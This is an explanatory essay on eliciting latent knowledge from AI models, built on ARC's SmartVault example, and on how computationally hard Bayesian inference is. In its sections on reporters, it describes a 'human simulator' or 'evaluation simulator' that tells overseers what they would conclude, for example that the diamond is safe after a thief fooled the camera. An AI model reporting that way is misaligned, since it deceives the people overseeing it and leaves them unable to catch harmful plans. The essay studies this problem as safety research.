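# Intractable inference in a model's world model and the limits of extracting its knowledge

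## What does it mean to extract knowledge from a model, and where does inference come in?

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. The usual worry is that the model will give a convenient answer instead of a true one. A separate worry is that a model may contain everything that determines an answer and still need an enormous calculation to produce it.

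The running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the actuators. Its main component is a predictor, a trained model that uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system learns to imitate their judgments. It then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage scores well. Many of the sequences are too intricate for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them almost entirely by the footage.

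A plan can produce good footage and still lose the diamond, for example by letting a thief swap the stone for a fake or by leaving a picture hanging in front of the lens. The predictor got this footage right, and it is hard to see how it could do that for a complicated plan without representing somewhere that the camera would stop showing the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

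The diamond's location is a latent variable, a fact about the world that is not among the observations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fact is latent only relative to an observer, and that the relevant observer here is the person asking. It defines an honest answer as the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. This definition assumes that the agent can work out which value is most probable. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that an agent with more computing power may get more out of a model than an agent with less, but it assumes that every agent makes optimal use of its model. That assumption removes the whole computational difficulty, and a Bayesian network is the simplest place to see how large that difficulty is.

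### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents, and each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of one world, a complete assignment of values to the variables, so the tables together define a joint distribution over all possible worlds.

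A simple model of a diamond vault has three yes-or-no variables, with invented probabilities. *T* is whether a theft takes place, *S* is whether someone hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and *C* is whether the camera shows a diamond. Arrows run from *T* to *S*, and from both *T* and *S* to *C*. The probability of a theft is P(*T*) = 0.01. Thieves hang up the picture nine times in ten, and nobody else ever does. The camera shows a diamond if there was no theft or the picture is up, and an empty pedestal otherwise.

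Now the camera shows a diamond. How probable is a theft? Bayes' rule gives

P(*T* | *C*) = P(*C* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*C*) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.009) ≈ 0.009.

The sighting lowers the probability of theft from 1% to about 0.9%, so the camera is nearly useless against thieves this careful. If they hung up the picture only one time in ten, the same sighting would lower the probability to about 0.1%.

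Inference means computing how probable the values of some variables are, given the known values of others. In the small vault, this meant summing over *S*, the one variable that was not part of the question. With *n* yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ worlds to sum over. For 300 variables, that is a 91-digit number, larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better methods use the structure of the graph to avoid listing every world, and on some graphs they are fast.

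Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works like this on a much larger scale. It fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the actions, computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes given those values, and outputs the part that concerns future footage. They expect real neural networks to reason in a messy way, with heuristics, loose correlations, bits of deduction and methods nobody has thought of, and they use the Bayesian network as a test case. ARC's research method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for any coherent situation in which it would fail. A predictor that does inference in a Bayesian network is logically consistent and physically possible, so the builder loses if the strategy fails on it, however unlikely such a predictor may be.

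ARC's researchers also think that a realistic predictor would probably do something similar to this inference among other things, and that its messiness would not make honest reporting easier. They present both claims as judgments. They allow that messiness could delay the problem, and give a caricatured example in which a method that works on tidy networks of up to 10⁹ parameters might work on messy ones of up to 10¹². The test case is useful for studying how much computation is needed because computer scientists know a great deal about how hard inference in a Bayesian network is. How much of that knowledge applies to a trained model depends on how closely the model resembles the test case, which ARC's method was not meant to determine.

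### Sampling and conditioning

Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote that drawing a random world from a Bayesian network is easy, but computing the distribution given an observation can be very hard because that requires finding the best explanation for the observation.

Forward sampling is the easy direction. The textbook section *8.6 Stochastic Simulation*, from *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, describes ordering the variables so that parents come before their children, then drawing each in turn. For the small vault, that means drawing *T* with a 1% chance of a theft, then *S* from the row of its table that matches the result, then *C*. A network with a million nodes takes a million draws, which a computer can do easily.

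The obvious way to use sampling for inference is to draw many worlds and keep only those that agree with the observation. If the camera in the small vault shows an empty pedestal, one world in a thousand remains. Bacchus explains in *Bayes net sampling*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, that this procedure rejects almost every sample when the observation has a low probability. Real footage is far less probable than one in a thousand. If an observation contains just 100 bits that are each as unpredictable as a coin toss, about one world in 10³⁰ matches it. Bacchus also describes a remedy, likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed variables at their observed values and reweights each sample to correct the bias. It helps less when the observations are at the bottom of the graph, because the procedure still draws the causes above them without taking the observations into account,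 and nearly all the samples end up with a weight close to zero.

Remedies of this kind don't help with a good cipher. Writing a message, picking a key and encrypting the message is a short forward computation, which a network can represent in a few small tables. The network could then generate any number of pairs of message and ciphertext. But an observer who sees only a ciphertext has to work backward to the message, and no feasible computation would do that. Christiano and colleagues use this as their extreme case of intractable inference, and as a reason to doubt that exact inference could be feasible in any realistic model of the world.

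### Direct translator and human simulator

Suppose that the predictor has finished its inference. There are then two quite different things that a reporter could do with the result.

ARC wants the direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. A person may think of the diamond as being "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and returns the human label for its location. The alternative, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted part, and reports what a person would conclude from them. If a thief has fooled the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports the theft.

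It is hard to train for one reporter rather than the other, because people can label only the cases they understand, and on those cases both reporters give the same answers. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator even fits them better. Friedl and colleagues call this reporter the evaluation simulator, since the feedback need not come from a person. They prove that a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator even when all the training feedback is correct, if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under a range of stronger and weaker oversight, still describes its problem in terms of the two reporters.

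ARC also gives a version precise enough to write as code, set in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. The predictor holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, deletes the histories that conflict with the observations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. When asked whether a certain object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories in which the cells there form the right pattern. The human simulator takes the predicted counts, applies human beliefs about how objects behave, and reports the probability that a person would arrive at. Both are defined exactly, but neither could run as a program because a single block has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible starting positions.

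The test case assumes that the predictor has already done its inference. This does no harm for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work. But the direct translator depends on the assumption, because it looks up a distribution that the predictor has already computed. If a real predictor produces good footage without ever determining where the diamond is, there is nothing to look up, and the reporter has to do the missing inference itself.

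### Hard problems, and what there is to pay for

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how the number of computing steps grows with the length of the input. A problem is in P, or solvable in polynomial time, if some method solves every instance of length *n* in at most about *n*ᵏ steps for a fixed *k*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two procedures. Euclid's algorithm checks whether two numbers share a factor, and trial division looks for the factors of one number by trying every smaller number in turn. Doubling the number of digits roughly doubles the number of divisions in Euclid's algorithm but squares it in trial division.

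NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of extra information is enough to confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. Mole's *Computational Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a very long time to put together but can be checked at a glance once it is finished. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all specialists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of the corresponding counting problems, such as how many different arrangements of the jigsaw's pieces fit. Seeing one arrangement that fits doesn't answer that question. Computing a probability in a Bayesian network is similar, because the probability of an event is a weighted count of the worlds in which it happens. Russell and Song's Berkeley lecture slides,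 *Bayes Nets*, class exact inference as both NP-hard and #P-hard.

These labels describe the worst case. Mole gives the example of Tetris, where certain questions about the best play are NP-hard because one can construct very hard sequences of blocks. We can infer almost nothing from this about the random sequences that players actually meet. Likewise, even if some questions about a trained model's world are intractable, the question about the diamond may not be.

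Getting answers out of a model takes computation or effort at three stages. The first is finding a reporter, which happens once and consists of the training run or interpretive work that produces it. The second is running the reporter on one question about one input. The third is checking the answer, which means doing whatever a sceptic must do to become convinced of it. Christiano and colleagues limit the first two in their problem statement. Training a model that can answer questions should take a similar amount of computation to training one that cannot, and the finished model should run in similar time. They set no limit on checking a single answer.

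Making answers easier to obtain does not necessarily make them easier to verify. Amortised inference takes a lot of computation to train a network once, after which the network gives quick approximate answers to a whole range of inference questions, but those answers may be no easier to verify than before. Finding the key to an encrypted message may be hopeless, yet anyone given a proposed message and key can encrypt the message and compare the result with the original. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to show a latent variable becoming observable. Astronomers laboriously calculated the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle confirmed it with a telescope in September 1846. The judges in the SmartVault cannot check a prediction by observation in this way, because they must approve or reject a plan before anything in it has happened.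 There is also no obvious evidence that would show them that an answer such as "the probability of theft is 0.9%" is right.

One question is whether a reporter that is feasible to find, run and check could answer the questions people care about when the predictor's world contains inference problems that no computer could solve. The other is whether a model knows an answer that its tables determine but only an infeasible computation could recover. ARC offers informal criteria for "knowledge" but no definition.

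## How hard is it to answer a question from a Bayesian network?

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network made only of coin tosses and logic gates, and the construction is simple enough to do by hand.

### Turning a formula into a network

The puzzle is satisfiability. A formula contains variables that can each be true or false, grouped into clauses. Each entry in a clause is either a variable or the negation of one. A clause holds if at least one of its entries is true, and the formula holds if all its clauses do. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes the formula hold. With three entries per clause it is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP itself. A smaller example, with two entries per clause, is

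(*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₃).

Tacettin (2002) goes through Cooper's construction in stages in *A Polynomial Transformation from Vertex Cover Problem to Exact Inference Problem*. Each variable becomes a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2. Each clause becomes a node with arrows from the variables in it. Its table contains only zeros and ones, so the node is true exactly when the clause holds. An output node *Y* is true exactly when all the clause nodes are true.

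The construction connects the clause nodes to *Y* through a chain of intermediate nodes, because making all *m* clause nodes parents of *Y* would require a table with 2ᵐ rows. The first node in the chain is true if the first two clauses hold. Each later node is true if the node before it is true and the next clause holds, and the last node is *Y*. Each node in the chain needs a table with only four rows. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 three-entry clauses becomes a network with fewer than 15,000 table rows, which a laptop can write out in a moment.

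The small formula has eight possible settings:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₁ or *x*₂ | not *x*₁ or *x*₃ | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
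| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |

The rows are equally probable because the coins are fair and independent. *Y* is true in four of the eight, so P(*Y*) = 1/2. If we observe that *Y* is true, only those four rows remain. *x*₃ is true in three of them, so P(*x*₃ | *Y*) = 3/4.

With *n* variables, each setting has probability 1/2ⁿ, and *Y* is true for exactly the settings that satisfy the formula. P(*Y*) is therefore above zero if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Anyone with a fast way to tell whether a probability in a network exceeds zero could build the network for any formula and check P(*Y*) to learn whether the formula is satisfiable.

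Forward sampling is as easy here as in any other network, since it means tossing *n* coins and checking the clauses, but it is no use for finding a rare solution. If a formula with 300 variables has a single solution, a computer drawing a billion worlds per second would need more than 10⁷³ years on average to find it.

### Counting solutions

Every solution adds 1/2ⁿ to P(*Y*), so multiplying the exact probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. In the small example, this gives 1/2 × 8 = 4 solutions. Students use this fact in the University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment 4* to show that exact inference is at least as hard as every counting problem in #P.

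Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. A formula without negations always has a solution, because setting every variable to true satisfies it, so P(*Y*) is above zero. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the solutions of such formulas is still intractable, even with severe limits on clause length and on how often each variable appears. For formulas with two entries per clause, like the one above, a known method decides satisfiability in time proportional to the formula's length, but nobody has a fast way to count the solutions.

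Kwisthout and de Campos (2015) note in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that inference is still hard in a network with just two layers, a top row of coin flips and a bottom row of "or" nodes that supply the observations. Simple models for medical diagnosis have a similar structure, with diseases in the top row and symptoms in the bottom one.

Deciding whether a probability is above one half is not much easier than calculating it exactly. Often this is all people need to know, since Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer to a question as the most probable value, and a yes-or-no question has only two. In Cooper's network, P(*Y*) exceeds 1/2 if most settings satisfy the formula, and Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, classes such threshold questions as PP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in PP if some fast randomised program answers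 "yes" with probability above one half, by however small a margin, exactly when "yes" is right.

PP-complete problems are at least as hard as satisfiability. To see why, suppose we have any formula. We can add a new variable *z* and form "the formula or *z*". Half of all settings have *z* true and so satisfy the new formula. More than half satisfy it exactly when the original formula has at least one solution. If the original has 300 variables and one solution, the probability that a uniformly random setting satisfies the new formula is 1/2 + 2⁻³⁰¹.

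Nobody deciding whether to approve a plan for the vault would care about a difference of 2⁻³⁰¹. If near-ties like this were the only hard cases, a rough estimate would be good enough in practice.

### Approximate answers

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby studied rough estimates of probabilities in 1993. How hard it is to make such an estimate depends on the kind of error allowed and on whether the question includes an observation. Huggins (2013) defines two kinds of error in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. An estimate of a probability *p* has an absolute error of at most ε if it lies between *p* − ε and *p* + ε, and a relative error of at most ε if it lies between *p*/(1 + ε) and *p*(1 + ε). If the true probability is 0.001 and ε is 0.1, an estimate of 0.05 meets the absolute standard but is far outside the relative one.

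Without an observation, it is easy to estimate an event's probability with a small absolute error by forward sampling worlds and counting how often the event happens. About 18,500 worlds are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, however large the network is. This is compatible with Cooper's result because an estimate within 0.01 cannot distinguish a probability of 0 from one of 2⁻³⁰⁰. An estimate with a guaranteed relative error would distinguish them, since it has to be zero if the true probability is zero and positive otherwise. Relative approximation is therefore NP-hard even without observations.

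Once the question includes an observation, a small absolute error is also hard to guarantee. Tacettin reports that Dagum and Luby used Cooper's network to prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an absolute error of any fixed size below 1/2. Always answering "one half" guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

To see why, suppose that we observe *Y* to be true and have a fast method with an error below 1/2. We can use it to find a solution:

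1. Estimate P(*x*₁ | *Y*). Set *x*₁ to true if the estimate is above one half, and to false otherwise.
2. Simplify the formula to take account of this choice, then do the same for *x*₂, and so on.
3. When every variable has a value, check whether the formula holds.

If *x*₁ is true in every solution, the correct probability is 1, so the estimate is above 1/2 and we correctly set *x*₁ to true. If *x*₁ is false in every solution, the correct probability is 0 and we correctly set it to false. If there are solutions of both kinds, either choice works. We therefore find a solution whenever one exists. In the small example, P(*x*₁ | *Y*) is exactly 1/2, so we might set *x*₁ to true. The second clause then forces *x*₃ to be true, so the probability of *x*₃ is now 1, and any estimate with an error below 1/2 leads to the right choice.

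The procedure depends on the estimates only where the correct probability is 0 or 1, so some of the hard cases have certain answers. For example, a theft can be certain given the network and the footage, yet it may be infeasible to distinguish this from a case where a theft is impossible.

Randomised methods that may sometimes fail don't get around this. Huggins explains that such a method would put all of NP inside RP, the class of problems that randomised programs can solve quickly without ever wrongly answering "yes". Complexity theorists consider that about as unlikely as P being equal to NP. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* extends the hardness result to several looser guarantees that people use in practice, hoping to make the computation efficient.

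Kwisthout uses these results to reject an argument from cognitive science that the mind avoids the intractability of Bayesian inference by only approximating it. Kwisthout calls this reasoning "fundamentally flawed", because finding a good enough explanation is also NP-hard on any reasonable definition of "good enough". The same objection applies to the claim that a neural network can avoid the problem merely by approximating. Anyone who makes that claim would need to say what about the network's task makes approximation feasible.

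In 1997, Dagum and Luby identified one condition under which a randomised method can approximate probabilities in polynomial time with a small relative error. The condition is that, for each value of each variable, the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities the table assigns to it, over all combinations of the parents' values, is never too large. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle, since Cooper's logic gates have probabilities of zero and one, which make the ratio infinite.

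The vault example also fails this test, because the picture goes up with probability 0.9 if there is a theft and 0 if there isn't. Some noise in every table would keep the ratios finite, and real cameras are noisy. But Tacettin mentions that the guarantee also requires the number of observed variables to stay fixed as the network grows. Camera footage contains an enormous number of observed variables, so the guarantee would not cover a realistic predictor even with noise in every table.

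### The most probable explanation

A reporter might also describe what probably happened instead of giving the probability of one fact. The most probable explanation (MPE) is the most probable setting of all the unobserved variables. The answer to a maximum a posteriori (MAP) query is the most probable setting of only some of them, after summing over the others.

MPE and MAP queries can give opposite answers. Suppose that, given the footage, there is a 60% chance of a theft, divided equally among ten methods of stealing the diamond, and a 40% chance that nothing happened, which is possible in only one way. Each method of theft has a probability of 6%, so the MPE is that nothing happened. A MAP query about the theft alone sums over the methods and returns "theft". A reporter that took the diamond's location from the MPE would report that the diamond was safe when it was probably gone.

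Kwisthout gives the complexity classes for yes-or-no versions of the questions. The last column is for polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

| Question | Any network | Polytree |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability of a value, given the observations, above a threshold? | PP-complete | easy if each node has few parents |
| Does some complete explanation have a joint probability with the observations above a threshold? | NP-complete | easy if each node has few parents |
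| Does some setting of the chosen variables pass the threshold after summing over the rest? | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NP-complete |

The MPE question is in NP because a complete explanation leaves no variables to sum over, so you can check a candidate by multiplying the matching table entries and comparing the product with the threshold. If the threshold instead applies to the explanation's probability given the observations, the question becomes PP-complete, because you must also divide by the probability of the observations, and computing that is itself an inference problem.

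A MAP query may have exponentially many settings to choose from, and computing the probability of each one may involve a sum over exponentially many worlds. The class NPᴾᴾ reflects both difficulties. It contains the problems for which one could quickly confirm a "yes" using a machine that answered PP questions in one step. Park and Darwiche, in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, showed that MAP stays hard on networks where the other two questions are easy. According to Kwisthout, they also proved that it remains NPᴾᴾ-complete in networks of depth two with no observations and with every probability close to one half, so noise does not make MAP easy. De Campos, in *New Complexity Results for MAP in Bayesian Networks*, found an efficient approximation scheme for networks that have both a simple enough graph and few values per variable.

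A question about the diamond alone avoids the extra difficulty, because it has only a few possible answers and one can compute the probability of each and compare them. Finding the most probable account of everything the thieves did could be much harder.

### What makes inference easy

We didn't actually need to list all eight settings of the small formula. *x*₂ appears only in the first clause and *x*₃ only in the second, so once *x*₁ has a value, we can deal with them separately. If *x*₁ is true, the first clause holds automatically and the second holds with probability 1/2, depending on *x*₃. If *x*₁ is false, the second clause holds automatically and the first holds with probability 1/2, depending on *x*₂. This gives

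P(*Y*) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Variable elimination is the general form of this shortcut. artint.info's *8 Reasoning with Uncertainty* describes it as dynamic programming that exploits conditional independence. The algorithm removes, one at a time, the variables that are not part of the question. To remove a variable, it multiplies all the tables that contain that variable and sums over the variable's values, leaving a new table over the other variables in those tables. In a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, where each depends only on the one before, no step involves more than two variables, so a few hundred multiplications replace a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ worlds.

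The method needs a lot of computation when removing a variable creates a large table. The size of the tables depends on the order in which variables are removed, and treewidth measures how small the best order can keep them. It is defined on the moralised graph, which is made by connecting every two parents of the same node and then ignoring the direction of all the arrows. Removing a variable from this graph connects all of its remaining neighbours to one another. The treewidth *w* is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, under the order that keeps this number smallest. Kwisthout describes treewidth more loosely as a measure of how local the dependencies are. It tends to be low when the variables form small groups with few connections between them, and high when connections spread across the whole network.

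Answering a question from a network of *n* yes-or-no variables with treewidth *w* takes roughly *n* × 2ʷ⁺¹ steps. With 100 variables and a treewidth of 10, that is about 200,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. If the treewidth is 60 instead, it is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, or roughly 7,000 years at a billion steps per second. Raising the treewidth by one doubles the number of steps, as does doubling the number of variables.

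Models of physical space can easily have a high treewidth. A square grid of variables, each connected to its neighbours, has a treewidth at least equal to the number of variables along a side. A 60 by 60 grid is already too large for variable elimination, and Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with a node for every point in space.

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give hidden Markov models as a useful case where inference is efficient. In such a model, a hidden state changes from one moment to the next and produces an observation each time, much as the contents of a vault produce camera footage. The graph is a chain of these states with one observation attached to each, so its treewidth is 1. But the formula above assumes two values per variable, and a hidden state that records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about a room has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values. Kwisthout points out that one could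 merge any network into a single node in this way, but that node's table would then be exponentially large.

In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved that no method can handle arbitrary networks of high treewidth in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* greater than 1, satisfiability with three entries per clause and *n* variables takes at least about *c*ⁿ steps in the worst case. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a satisfiability method that was slower than polynomial but faster than exponential would refute the hypothesis without refuting P ≠ NP.

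Their proof resembles Cooper's. It starts from constraint satisfaction, where the task is to choose values for a set of variables so that certain pairs of them fit together. Dániel Marx had already shown that the running time this problem requires grows steeply with treewidth. The translation into a Bayesian network uses a node for each variable, a node for each constraint, and "and" nodes to combine the constraints. Kwisthout and colleagues spread the "and" nodes out to follow the structure of the original problem, which raises the treewidth by at most three. A single "and" node with every constraint as a parent would raise it much more, because all of its parents would become neighbours. With this translation, a fast method for high-treewidth networks would also be a fast method for high-treewidth constraint problems. The result holds even when no variables have been observed.

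The theorem rules out only a fast method that accepts arbitrary networks of high treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues leave open whether some families of such networks have other features that a specialised method could use. The difficulty of inference also depends on the numbers in the tables, which don't affect treewidth. Suppose that each clause node in Cooper's network were true when an odd number of its parents were true, instead of when at least one was. The formula would then be a system of linear equations, and Gaussian elimination would count its solutions quickly, even if the graph had high treewidth. Showing that a trained predictor's variables depend on each other in complicated ways is therefore not enough to show that inference in it is hard.

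### Worst cases and trained networks

Kwisthout and de Campos stress that an NP-hardness result only rules out a polynomial-time method that works for all instances. Cooper's proof relies on networks that encode difficult logic puzzles, and it gives no reason to think that a typical question about a trained network, such as where the diamond is, would depend on such a puzzle.

Training can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. Valtorta and Loveland (1992), in *On the Complexity of Belief Network Synthesis and Refinement*, proved that choosing a belief network's numbers to fit a set of test cases is NP-hard even when the graph is a simple tree. It stays hard if approximate values are enough, if the network has to fit only a certain percentage of the cases, or if an expert supplies good estimates to start from. They mention similar results for neural networks. Yet companies now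 routinely train neural networks with billions of parameters. They can do this because the data come from the real world and they don't need the best possible fit. Inference about the diamond might be feasible for similar reasons.

There is less reason for optimism if the cases are not a random sample. The SmartVault searches for plans with good predicted footage, so a reporter that works on nearly all plans could still fail on the ones the search selects. This doesn't show that the search would find computationally hard questions, but good average performance on ordinary plans would be weak evidence that it wouldn't.

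All of these hardness results also depend on P being different from NP, or on a stronger assumption. Nobody has settled whether P and NP differ. If they are equal, satisfiability and approximate counting have polynomial-time methods, though exact counting might still be hard. A proof that they differ would confirm that the worst cases are hard, but would not settle whether typical cases are. Arguing that typical cases are hard requires stronger assumptions, like those that cryptographers make about their ciphers.

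## Can a model predict well when questions about its hidden variables are intractable?

A trained predictor does a limited amount of computation for each frame of footage, so anything it works out to make a prediction must be feasible to compute. This might seem to make the hardness results irrelevant, because a model that predicts well has already done whatever inference its predictions required, and none of that inference can have been intractable.

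The argument is sound, but it covers only the questions the predictor must answer to do its job. Training rewards correct predictions of what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far, while people want to ask about the hidden causes of the footage. Both answers can follow from the same model of the world even when the first is easy to compute and the second is infeasible.

### Multiplying and factoring

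Suppose a machine in the vault picks two random primes, multiplies them and shows the product on a screen. A model can simulate this by following the same steps in order. It draws 61 and 53, multiplies them and outputs 3233. If someone then asks for the factors, the model can return 61 and 53 from memory. But if 3233 comes from the real screen, the model has no record of the primes and has to factor the number. That takes at most 16 trial divisions, by the primes from 2 to 53. For a product of two 1,024-bit primes, which has about 617 digits, no publicly known method would finish in a practical amount of time on any existing computer.

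Each RSA challenge number is a product of two primes and serves as a test of factoring methods. The largest one publicly factored has 896 bits, or 270 digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two 135-digit factors, which were found on 19 September 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says this was the second record in 16 days. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the run took ten days and did work that would take a single graphics chip about 30 years. On 1 December, the monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed 896 bits as the record and estimated that a 2,048-bit number would be about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor. At that ratio, it would take one chip about a trillion years.

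A predictor has little need of the factors to predict what the screen will show. There are roughly 2²⁰²⁶ products of two 1,024-bit primes among nearly 2²⁰⁴⁸ whole numbers of similar size. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over all those numbers would have a prediction error only about 22 bits per product, or 1%, higher than a perfect predictor's. It could reduce this gap by assigning no probability to even numbers. Once the product is on the screen, training gives no reward for being able to name its factors.

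If the factors affect later footage, for example because the screen shows the smaller prime an hour after the product, a perfect predictor would have to factor the product. A real model would predict those digits badly however long it trained, but it could still predict everything else in the room. Good prediction is therefore evidence that a model has done the inference its successful predictions depended on. We learn little from it about hidden variables that don't affect the footage, or that affect only the parts the model gets wrong.

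Multiplying two large primes is a candidate for a one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Even if factoring were proved NP-hard, nearly every product could still be easy to factor, and multiplication would then not be one-way. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, every easily computed function would be easy to invert. But P and NP could differ even if no one-way functions exist.

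### Generating and evaluating

Computer scientists studied the difference between simulating a process and answering questions about it long before modern generative models. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguished between two ways to represent a probability distribution: a generator, which turns random bits into samples from the distribution, and an evaluator, which takes a possible output and returns its probability.

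One of their examples uses only coin tosses and "or" gates. Each output bit depends on at most three coins and is on if at least one of them lands heads. Generating a sample is trivial, but computing the probability of a given output is #P-hard. The proof again turns a logic formula into a circuit. There is a coin for each variable and an extra coin for each possible clause "*x*ᵢ or *x*ⱼ". For each clause, one output shows the extra coin, and another is on if the extra coin or the coin for *x*ᵢ or *x*ⱼ lands heads.

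Consider an output in which the second bit is on for every clause. If a clause's extra coin shows tails, *x*ᵢ or *x*ⱼ must be heads, so the clause must hold. If the extra coin shows heads, the second bit is on regardless, so the clause adds no constraint. We can therefore encode any formula made of such clauses in the output by choosing which extra coins show tails. The probability of the output is then the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula, divided by 2 once for each extra coin. These are the formulas without negations, whose solutions are easy to find but intractable to count.

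Despite this, Kearns and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns the circuit exactly from its outputs. A gate that depends on *k* coins is off with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the learner can work out *k* from how often the gate is off. To find out whether two gates share a coin, it counts how often both are off. For two gates with two coins each, this happens one time in eight if they share a coin and one time in sixteen if they share none. Similar counts for small groups of gates reveal the rest of the wiring. A learner can therefore have a correct account of how the data arise while questions about that account remain intractable.

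A second example in the same paper hides a coin toss in a number. Let *N* be the product of two large primes. Each sample consists of *N* and a number *y*, which is a square modulo *N* if the coin landed heads and a non-square if it landed tails. The quadratic residue assumption, standard in cryptography, is that nobody can feasibly tell the two cases apart without knowing the factors of *N*.

A learner can imitate this source by storing a large batch of samples, then generating each new one by picking a stored *y* at random and multiplying it by a random square modulo *N*. This multiplication doesn't change whether *y* is a square. Modulo 15, for example, 4 is a square and 7 is not. Multiplying each by the square 4 gives 1, which is a square, and 13, which is not. The new samples therefore have almost the right proportion of heads, and a larger batch brings the proportion closer, but the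 learner cannot tell how the coin landed in any of them.

The simulated prime machine could at least report the factors of the products it made itself. Here the learner reproduces the data almost perfectly but cannot report the hidden variable even for its own samples. An efficient evaluator exists, since a program with the two primes written into it could classify every *y* quickly, but that program is hard to find from the data. Finding a reporter can therefore take a prohibitive amount of computation even when running it would take very little.

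If one-way functions exist, there are also distributions with small generators that no efficient learner can imitate. Kearns and colleagues construct these from pseudo-random functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, so a model trained on such data would predict badly.

Assigning probabilities to outputs can also be easier than generating them. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but cannot feasibly find a generator that even approximates the distribution. So a model that assigns accurate probabilities to finished footage might be unable to produce realistic footage, and showing that a model has one ability doesn't show that it has the other.

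### Predicting text from left to right

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. Conditioning on the beginning of a text is easy, because the model continues from there. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that conditioning on something later in the text is hard in general.

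Their construction is a model that writes *m* random bits and then checks whether they satisfy a formula built into it. If they do, the model ends the text; otherwise it writes one more random symbol first. Every step is quick, but the probability that the text ends right after the *m* bits is the fraction of bit settings that satisfy the formula, so computing it is #P-hard. Sampling correctly from the texts of length *m* would require finding settings that satisfy the formula. The condition can also be simple. For example, *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that computing the probability that a text of a certain length ends in the word "love" requires a sum over all the texts that could come before it.

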